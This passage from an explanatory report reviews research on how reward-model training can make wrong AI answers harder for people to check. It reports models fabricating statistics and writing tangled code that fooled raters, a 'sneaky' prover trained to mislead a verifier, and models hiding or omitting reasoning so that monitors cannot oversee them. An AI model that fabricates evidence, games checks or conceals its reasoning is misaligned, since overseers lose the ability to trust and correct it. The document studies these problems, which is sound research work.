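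This kind of correction also removes only the biases someone has thought to measure. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site that began as Chatbot Arena added two more corrections in May 2026, because people voting through a new source had favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. An unfamiliar format would be harder to correct for, because notation that is routine for one voter can be new to another. Counting the symbols in an answer wouldn't be enough without knowing who was reading it.

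A deeper problem is that a style term shifts right and wrong answers by the same amount. In the example with approving raters, subtracting 7 points from the unfamiliar format's approval rate would cancel its advantage, but raters would still have approved 90% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The correction removes the reward for using the format but doesn't help raters find errors in it.

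### Correcting reward models

Developers can apply similar corrections to reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained one to produce two scores, one for quality and one for format, so they could discard the format score. This reduced its preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Deleting all comparisons that contained these formats also worked, but removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

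The two-score method had trouble with bold text because fewer than 2% of the answers contained it. Correcting for bold text with the original version of the method cut the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat from 98% to 84%. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by skipping the correction for batches of data without the format. An unusual notation might be much rarer than bold text, so it could be hard to correct for even if developers knew about it.

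Later methods also depend on knowing what to look for:

- *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) brings preferences for bold text and lists close to 50% with another training method.
- *SteerRM* (2026) finds internal signals that respond to formatting, such as the markers for bold text. Several reward models share these signals, so developers can reuse the same correction.
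- *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and corrects for them when the reward model scores an answer.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the less polished answer. In each pair, the losing answer was at least 30% longer than the winner and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length and polish will get these pairs wrong. But the votes may be mistaken, so a high score means agreement with people rather than accuracy.

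Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on length, and its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (short pieces of text). Its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, but its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged.

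This suggests that a well-meant correction could lead to a format that is harder to check. If developers penalise long answers, a model might squeeze its reasoning into dense notation instead of leaving out what is unnecessary. The experiment didn't test for this, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't rule out such side effects by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Developers also have to train a language model with it and examine what that model writes, including features they weren't trying to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough measurements to rule out side effects.

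## An experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers harder to catch

A reward model's scores can't show whether a trained model's answers fool people, so researchers have to test those answers on human raters. Wen and colleagues trained two small language models and did this in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Raters approved many more wrong answers after the models were trained, on both a reading task and a programming task, and the wrong programs had also become harder to read.

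### Two tasks with known answers

To measure rater error, Wen and colleagues needed tasks whose right answers they could determine without the raters. For the reading task, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled the right answer to each question. The researchers kept two of the four answer choices, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it.

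The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and each test ran the program on one input and compared the output with the known answer.

The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Both have about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the size of the effects may not carry over to later models. Each model first learned to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning then changed it further. There were three training runs:

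- Reading with a task-specific reward. The reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions.
- Reading with a general reward. The reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- Programming. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The programming reward stood in for human judgement because there weren't enough human verdicts on such programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had relied heavily on simple tests they wrote themselves, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers picked the two tests that the initial model's programs passed most often.

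Passing the two easy tests was a fairly accurate stand-in for raters' approval. The correlation between them was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with approval.

### The raters and their time limits

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelance site Upwork. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs they chose.

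The researchers screened the raters and paid them more for correct verdicts. They started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then used a training phase to remove those who did badly, agreed blindly with the model, cheated or took too little care. Reading raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and programming raters could earn up to $9.

Raters judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated the chance that each answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval.

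In the three minutes allowed for the reading task, someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 750 words, about a fifth of a typical passage, leaving no time for the model's argument. Most raters presumably had to search the passage for the relevant part or trust the quotations in the argument.

### What happened to the error rates

| Training run | False positive rate before | After | Share of all verdicts that were wrong before | After |
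|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

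Raters' approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 on programming, while the models' accuracy barely improved. After the task-specific training, raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the training run, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The increase in mistakes was statistically significant in all three runs, though only just in the programming run (p = 0.049), which had ten raters.

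Raters didn't try less hard after the model's training, either. On the reading task, they used their full three minutes both before and after it. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

RLHF also affected how sure raters were. On the reading task, they were more often 100% confident in wrong answers. On the programming task, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

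In a further comparison on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the weak rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and a similar probe detected that code almost perfectly. The probe in this study did little better than guessing.

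### How the wrong answers changed

On the reading task, training mostly changed what the answers claimed. Both the initial and the trained models invented evidence, but raters found the trained models' inventions more convincing. In one case, a trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained models also contradicted themselves less. An initial model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which raters noticed.

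These answers might have fooled people in any layout, because adding a made-up statistic changes an answer's content, not its format.

The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one part of the job. Their cyclomatic complexity, which measures the number of separate routes through a program, was higher. A program with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each yes-or-no decision adds 1.

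In one pair of wrong programs, the initial model's version had a helper function called "check", where raters could easily find the mistake. The trained model's version had no helper functions, only nested loops and conditions. The raters resorted to writing tests, and they approved the program when it passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's version.

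The same thing happened with another pair of programs. The initial model's program was clearly structured, so raters could see that it didn't handle one of the conditions in the problem and rejected it without needing a test. They struggled to follow the trained model's program, wrote three tests, and were misled when it passed them. Both cases fit the earlier experiments on how the form of code affects its readers.

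### Why the result does not isolate format

The trained model's programs were also unusually good at passing simple tests, because training had rewarded passing two simple tests. Raters wrote simple tests too, so they might have approved just as many wrong programs if every program had been well organised.

One program in the study shows how much the raters' tests differed from the benchmark's. After it passed four tests that a rater had written, the rater became certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. If the rater's tests had been a random sample from the benchmark, the chance of passing all four would have been about one in 200 (0.268⁴).

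Raters often began by looking for places where a program might read past the end of a list, and the trained model's programs had fewer of these bugs than the initial model's. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and passed more simple tests, so they differed from the initial model's in at least three ways that could fool a rater.

Simplifying somewhat, the study filled in two cells of this table:

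| | Clear structure | Tangled structure |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs from the initial model | 29.6% approved | not measured |
| Bugs from the trained model | not measured | 47.9% approved |

The difference of 18.3 points could come from the bugs, the structure or both. To separate their effects, someone would have to test the other two combinations of bugs and structure. The case studies suggest that structure played a part, since raters complained that they couldn't follow the code, but they don't show how large a part.

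The study also doesn't show that raters' mistakes caused the drift towards tangled code. A program that passed the two tests earned the same reward whether or not anyone could read it, so the tangled structure must have been a by-product of something else. In terms of the approval formula, training raised the false positive rate f, but not by rewarding a format that raters had approved.

### A flaw in the training set-up

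In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found a more basic problem. They had planned to build on the study, but noticed that their reading models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Even the initial model supplied with the code answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

This seemed to happen because the software cut each story off after 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the right answer, and it classified 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories as insufficient. For most stories, the language model could therefore do little more than guess an answer and generate arguments for it.

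The reward model's input was even more limited. It included the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but none of the story. Without the story to check quotations against, an invented one could score as well as a real one. Training with such a reward model encourages convincing arguments much more than correct answers.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading run with the general reward under better conditions. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, had it reason before answering, and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. They found no reward hacking, which they define as the reward going up while accuracy goes down.

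Another run kept the newer model and prompts but again left out some of the story text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the model needed the full stories to learn to answer correctly. But there was no reward hacking, even with the text missing. This doesn't fit the critique's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The change of model or prompts must have made a difference as well.

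Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the problem Wen and colleagues describe. Raters can approve more wrong answers while accuracy stays flat, which is roughly what happened in Wen and colleagues' study. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and only new human judgements could show whether the corrected models still mislead people.

### The output limit and dense code

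The programming run had similar limits, though they did less damage. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, and a program cut off partway will usually fail its tests and receive no reward.

Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged denser programs. That could explain the missing helper functions, since defining a function and returning its result takes extra tokens. It explains the additional branches less well, because branches take extra tokens too. For the branches, they propose that a model with an incomplete problem description may add code for special cases that the missing part might have mentioned.

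They didn't retrain a model on the programming task to test either idea, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect there. If the output limit did cause the dense code, training would still have made answers harder to check without anyone intending it. But the cause would be a configuration setting, and better raters wouldn't have prevented it.

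### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The December 2025 version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers. They describe their study as a model organism, meaning a deliberately built example of a problem researchers want to study. On this view, a flawed reward was part of the design. They point out that they never instructed the models to deceive anyone, trained them on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly.

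They also argue that the set-up is realistic, because widely used training software often cuts off long inputs and many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They withheld the story from the reward model because real raters can't check a long text in a limited time.

The reply is persuasive about intent. A reward can be badly flawed even if nobody wants the model to exploit it, and nobody asked the model to fabricate statistics or write tangled code.

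It is less persuasive about realism. A rater with three minutes can search a story for a quotation, but a reward model that never receives the story has no text to check the quotation against. The raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the language model got only the beginning of the story. The original paper called its set-up "a standard RLHF pipeline" and did not mention these limits, so readers had no reason to think of the set-up as a model organism.

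### What survives the critique

The human measurements remain valid because the critique concerns how the models came to write misleading answers, not how raters responded to them. Raters working under time limits approved many more wrong answers after the models' RLHF training, despite trying at least as hard.

For the reading task, however, the result is best understood as a warning about rewards that can't distinguish true answers from false ones. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the one setting that Chandna and colleagues corrected, the model learned to answer more accurately instead.

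The programming result is more reliable. Its reward was a weak but real measure of whether the code worked, and the two easy tests reasonably approximate a hurried reviewer's check. However, the result comes from one small model and ten students, and nobody has repeated it.

The evidence about format is even weaker. The wrong programs became harder to read, and raters had trouble with them, but we can't tell from the study how many of the additional false positives raters would have avoided if the same programs had been easier to read.

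### Recent studies that come close

No published study seems to have measured how often raters under a time limit approve the same wrong answers presented in different forms. The experiment with joined and separate "if" statements comes close, but it covered only one kind of bug and used familiar code. Several newer studies vary the presentation of AI answers more widely.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. They inserted one error into some of the solutions and asked participants to find it. The results for four of the formats were:

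| Format | Found the faulty step | Saw an error in a sound solution | Favourite overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A list of smaller questions, answered in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A plan, followed by its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People found far fewer errors in the plan than in plain steps, but the plan was still the most popular format, though only by 13 people to 11. If raters reward what they like, training could favour a format that makes errors harder to find.

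The other figures are also less reliable than they look. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, so every percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements. The false alarm rates in the top two rows would be consistent with two people out of 26 and five out of 24.

Someone who picked the wrong step had still noticed that something was wrong, so the share who found the faulty step doesn't give the false positive rate either. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions differed in length, wording and detail as well as format, because each format used a different prompt.

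Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) controlled the content more tightly in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They used software to label the facts, steps and calculations in each solution to a school mathematics problem, then generated four presentations from the same labels. Each of 125 students saw ten solutions in one of the four presentations, with no time limit. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error.

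| Presentation | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group, so the share of correct verdicts doesn't show whether students checked carefully or were just suspicious. Finding the faulty step is better evidence of careful checking, and the interactive versions also did better than plain text on that measure.

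Those versions also had colour-coded numbers, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution. The three interactive versions shared most of these aids, so the most useful comparison is among them. They did not differ statistically significantly in correct verdicts. So putting the reasoning into code-like lines, which some students may rarely have had to check, did no detectable harm when students had plenty of time and good tools.

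Time limits may matter more. *HoT* (2025) gave people up to two minutes to judge answers with or without highlighted key facts. With highlights, they were about 15 seconds faster and recognised 84% of the correct answers, compared with 79% without. But they recognised fewer of the wrong answers, only 55%. Highlighting apparently made people more willing to approve answers, and training would reward that pattern when many answers are wrong.

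*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar result. People checked AI answers using either passages retrieved from the source document or explanations written by a language model. The explanations made them more reliant on the answers and worse at spotting wrong ones. However, an explanation also adds claims of its own, so the effect comes from content as well as form.

### Holding the error fixed

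An experiment to isolate the effect of format could start from the wrong programs that Wen and colleagues already have. Software can move the code from a program's helper functions into the places that use it, and programmers can divide a tangled program into functions, without changing what the program does. Both versions would pass or fail the same tests, so if raters approved one version more often, the tests couldn't be the reason.

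Doing this for programs written before and after training would fill in the two empty cells of the earlier table. If raters still approved 45% of the trained model's wrong programs in the clear form, most of the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% would come from the bugs, and rewriting the programs would do little good. If they approved only 32%, most of the rise would come from the structure.

Each rater should see a given program in only one form, chosen at random, because a bug found in one version is easy to spot in the other. The set should include correct programs, to show whether raters are catching more bugs or just rejecting more programs out of distrust. Raters should also say where the bug is, so that rejecting a buggy program by luck doesn't count as finding the bug.

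This would show whether the form matters, but not whether unfamiliarity is the reason. Testing that requires raters with different backgrounds, such as Lisp and Python programmers, who could check the same faulty calculations in prefix notation and in ordinary notation. If prefix notation is harder to check regardless of background, both groups should miss more errors in it, but if unfamiliarity is the problem, the Lisp programmers should miss few or no extra errors.

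Varying the time limit would help explain any effect. If raters miss more errors in the unfamiliar format when they have two minutes but not when they have ten, they probably ran out of time. If the difference remains at ten minutes, the unfamiliar format may have made wrong answers look right.

The experiment would need about 350 judgements of wrong answers in each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. That figure assumes the judgements are independent. One person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher, and ten raters would not be enough.

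Testing whether training selects for the form would also require training models. One model could learn from the verdicts of time-limited raters and another from actual correctness, with the same generous output limit for both. If hard-to-check answers became more common only in the model that learned from the raters, the raters' mistakes would be the likely cause. If such answers became more common in both models, the cause would lie elsewhere in the training.

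## Solutions that become hard to read when only the answer is rewarded

When a program can compare each answer with a known one, developers can reward correct answers directly, and raters' mistakes no longer affect training. The solutions can still become harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school math problems. The model got more of them right, but people found it harder to tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

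### How the solutions changed

The model had learned from mathematical text that included human-written derivations, so its first solutions looked familiar. The new training rewarded any solution with a correct final answer, regardless of how the steps were written. The only pressure to keep the original style was a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions were hitting the length limit.

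Solving a problem twice may help a model catch its mistakes, which would explain the first change. The reward did not depend on how long a person would need to read the result.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from the initial model, from the same model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and from a second training method. The raters had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if time ran out. The instructions asked them to overlook awkward language and judge the mathematics. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and left out four people who did no better than chance.

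Raters could reliably judge the initial model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Raters made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions, according to *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the study. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

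That error count combines wrong solutions that raters approved with correct ones that they rejected, so it doesn't show how much the false positive rate rose. It also doesn't isolate the effect of format. A solution that works through a problem three times contains more claims to check, and 45 seconds may not be enough. The problems may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers used only those for which a model had produced both correct and wrong solutions, and a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes on easy problems, so the problems selected for it may have been harder.

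### A format that nobody preferred

The strange format was a by-product of a reward that ignored readability, like the tangled code in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Correcting a reward model for style wouldn't have helped, because the training didn't use one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a similar problem in an early version of the model, R1-Zero, which suffered from "poor readability, and language mixing". Its training rewarded correct answers and the use of a simple template, and its reasoning could switch between languages within one response. For a reader who knows only one of the languages, part of the text is in an unfamiliar format.

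DeepSeek dealt with this by first training the next version on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, and by adding a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's finding that the language reward made the text more readable but caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance."

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found a more systematic drift. As reinforcement learning continued, models went back to reasoning in the language that dominated their original training data. Someone who asks a question in a less common language could therefore get reasoning they can't read.

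### Training for a weaker reader

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to convince a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier had used roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its original training. The method adapts a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, and it runs in rounds:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem. A program labels them correct or wrong by their final answers.
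2. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. It uses the same formula as a reward model, but learns from known answers instead of raters' choices.
3. The prover practises two roles, which it takes on according to its instructions. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the adversarial role, which the researchers call "sneaky", it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
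4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with a freshly trained verifier.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round usually fails in the next, because the verifier has been trained on examples of it. Training ends when the model in the adversarial role can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

An example from OpenAI shows how the helpful solutions changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The initial model wrote two short lines that gave Shawna's age as 3² and her father's as 9 · 5. 3² gives the right number, but the problem doesn't call for squaring. After five rounds, the model restated Aliya's age, wrote what it was about to calculate, and worked out 3 × 3 and 5 × 9 in separate steps. A reader can compare each calculation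 with a sentence in the problem.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call solutions checkable if two conditions hold. Suppose the verifier scores every solution from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly correct).

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- Soundness: for every problem, the verifier gives a score of 0 to any wrong solution, even one from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

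For a rater, this would mean never rejecting a correct solution from the helpful prover and never accepting an incorrect solution, even one designed to mislead. No real verifier achieves this, so the researchers looked for progress towards it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this definition of completeness confuses being correct with being easy to check. A model may get some problems wrong and still give easily checked solutions to the others. Their version requires only that the verifier accept every correct solution from the prover.

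The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score v and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. Let q be 1 for a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the adversarial role, and 0 otherwise. The reward r(v, q) has to meet two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A solution that fits its role should always get a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones should get higher rewards. A simple reward that meets both conditions is q(1 + v), where q is 1 if the solution fits its role and 0 if it doesn't, and v is its score for how convincing it is. In the helpful role, a correct solution would get 1.9 if its score were 0.9 and 1.2 if its score were 0.2. A wrong solution would get 0, however convincing it was.

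Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised game with such a reward, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game has a stable outcome. The verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the prover then responds as well as it can. An outcome is stable if neither can gain by changing strategy. The proof assumes the prover can produce any solution, so it doesn't guarantee that training real models will reach such an outcome.

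The reward that worked best in practice violated the first condition because it gave −1 to every solution that scored below average, even those that fit their role. A reward that followed the theory more closely worked less well.

### When the verifier learns the style

The researchers suspect that the theoretically better reward did worse because the helpful and adversarial roles quickly developed different styles. Most helpful solutions are correct and most adversarial ones are wrong, so if their styles differ, the verifier can predict correctness from style without checking any mathematics. A reward model can take the same shortcut when answers with bold text usually win.

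To test this, they trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. With the reward that worked best, the model identified the role almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but was close to guessing by the last. The verifier then had to rely on something other than style. With the other reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

The size of the verifier mattered too:

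| Verifier's training compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The prover improved, and wrong solutions that fooled the verifier became harder to produce |
| Equal | An accurate prover, but poor legibility and a verifier that got no harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father consisted largely of repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and arrived at 385 dollars. A verifier that weak may be unable to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover also causes problems, because the prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes when it plays the adversarial role. Kirchner and colleagues add that they may just have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

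Another possible reason a large verifier doesn't help is that it may follow solutions that people can't, so the prover can convince it without writing plainly. Developers who use a strong AI judge in place of human raters could run into the same problem.

### What happened to human accuracy

When the verifiers were a suitable size, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds of training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's, and more of them were correct. The raters gave no feedback during training, so what helped the small verifier seems to have helped people too.

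Human accuracy on the adversarial solutions fell over the rounds but remained fairly high. OpenAI's examples suggest that the later mistakes were harder to spot. An early wrong solution to the same age problem gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, and gets 15 for Shawna's age and 75 for her father's. The arithmetic is right, so a rater has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

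This second result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people judged the solutions over a month, spending one minute on each, and saw the rounds in order. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, which fatigue could explain but practice can't, since practice would have improved it.

If the result holds up, the training made raters better at judging a cooperative model and worse at judging a deceptive one. It therefore met only half of Kirchner and colleagues' definition of legibility to people, which also requires that wrong answers resembling correct ones don't fool raters. The verifier was trained on each round's tricks, but the raters were not.

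The pilot also included a version without roles, in which the prover was trained simply to get a high score from the verifier. This is close to ordinary RLHF. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly.

### The legibility tax

In Kirchner and colleagues' study, the prover trained to write readable solutions was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee put their accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively. OpenAI describes the prover's gain as half of the possible improvement. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax."

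Kim and Lee trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, with a similar method and found a larger accuracy gap. The model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 57.0% when they rewarded only correctness, but only to 22.3% with the prover-verifier method. They suggest this may be partly because their prover had no room to reason before writing its solution.

A tax of 20 points can cancel out the benefit of easier checking. In the invented example used earlier, raters who approve when unsure approved 30% of wrong answers in a familiar format and 55% in an unfamiliar one. At those rates, out of every 100 answers from each model, they would approve 12 of the readable model's 40 wrong answers and 11 of the 20 from the more accurate but less readable model. They would also approve more correct answers from the less readable model, 72 compared with 57. On these numbers, a developer would have little reason to choose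 the readable model.

The accuracy lost by training for readability may be avoidable, though. In this experiment, the model had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one model could solve the problem however it likes and another could then turn the result into a readable solution, the approach Kim and Lee tested. They also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were more readable.

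The method has been tried mainly on easy mathematics with fairly standard solutions, and it needs known answers for training. It is harder to apply where developers depend most on raters, such as on open-ended questions with no answer key.

### Can people read the reasoning of current models?

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before giving a separate answer, so the reasoning can be messy even when the answer is tidy. This may not affect a rater who sees only the answer, but it does affect anyone who wants to check how the model reached it.

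Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning about questions on events that overlap in time. Each person saw five examples of one type of reasoning and rated, on a five-point scale, whether they could follow each step without confusion. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 3.46, summaries of it scored 4.54, and reasoning generated by a simple program scored 4.84. Yet R1's reasoning was the best training material for three of the four smaller models that the researchers tested. The ratings measured how easy the reasoning felt to follow, and reasoning that feels easy to follow can still contain an error that readers miss.

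Other models may be able to use the same text well. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models increasingly long opening portions of each piece and recorded how often those models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh for helpfulness.

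There were clear exceptions, however. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate models, came first, and DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning people had found hard to follow, came third. A small model's success with a text therefore does not always show that people can read it, although the two went together in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment.

Roytburg and colleagues left out models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. Someone who reads a clear summary can't tell how readable the original reasoning was.

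### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that the opportunity to oversee models by reading their reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. There was still some reassuring evidence in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models could do little to control what their reasoning contained when asked to.

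By September, OpenAI was reporting a decline. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the model's reasoning is shorter, often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and is sometimes empty.

More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its tests of new models that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

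AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This is not quite the same as readability, since perfectly readable reasoning does little for monitorability if it leaves out the important part.

One AISI test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was at most about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, gave a similar estimate, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass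 seven minutes by 2028.

凤凰网 reports that AISI also found recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

Rewarding correct answers can't fully explain these changes. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, before any reinforcement learning. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what their reasoning shows.

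A final answer can still be checkable without a chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from an account of how a model actually reasoned, and a rater can verify a clear proof without knowing how the model found it. But the rater must then rely entirely on the steps in the answer and needs enough time to read them.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. This stage doesn't directly reward readability, so reasoning could in principle become more informative to an AI monitor but remain hard for a person to read.

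## Rewriting answers into a standard form before review

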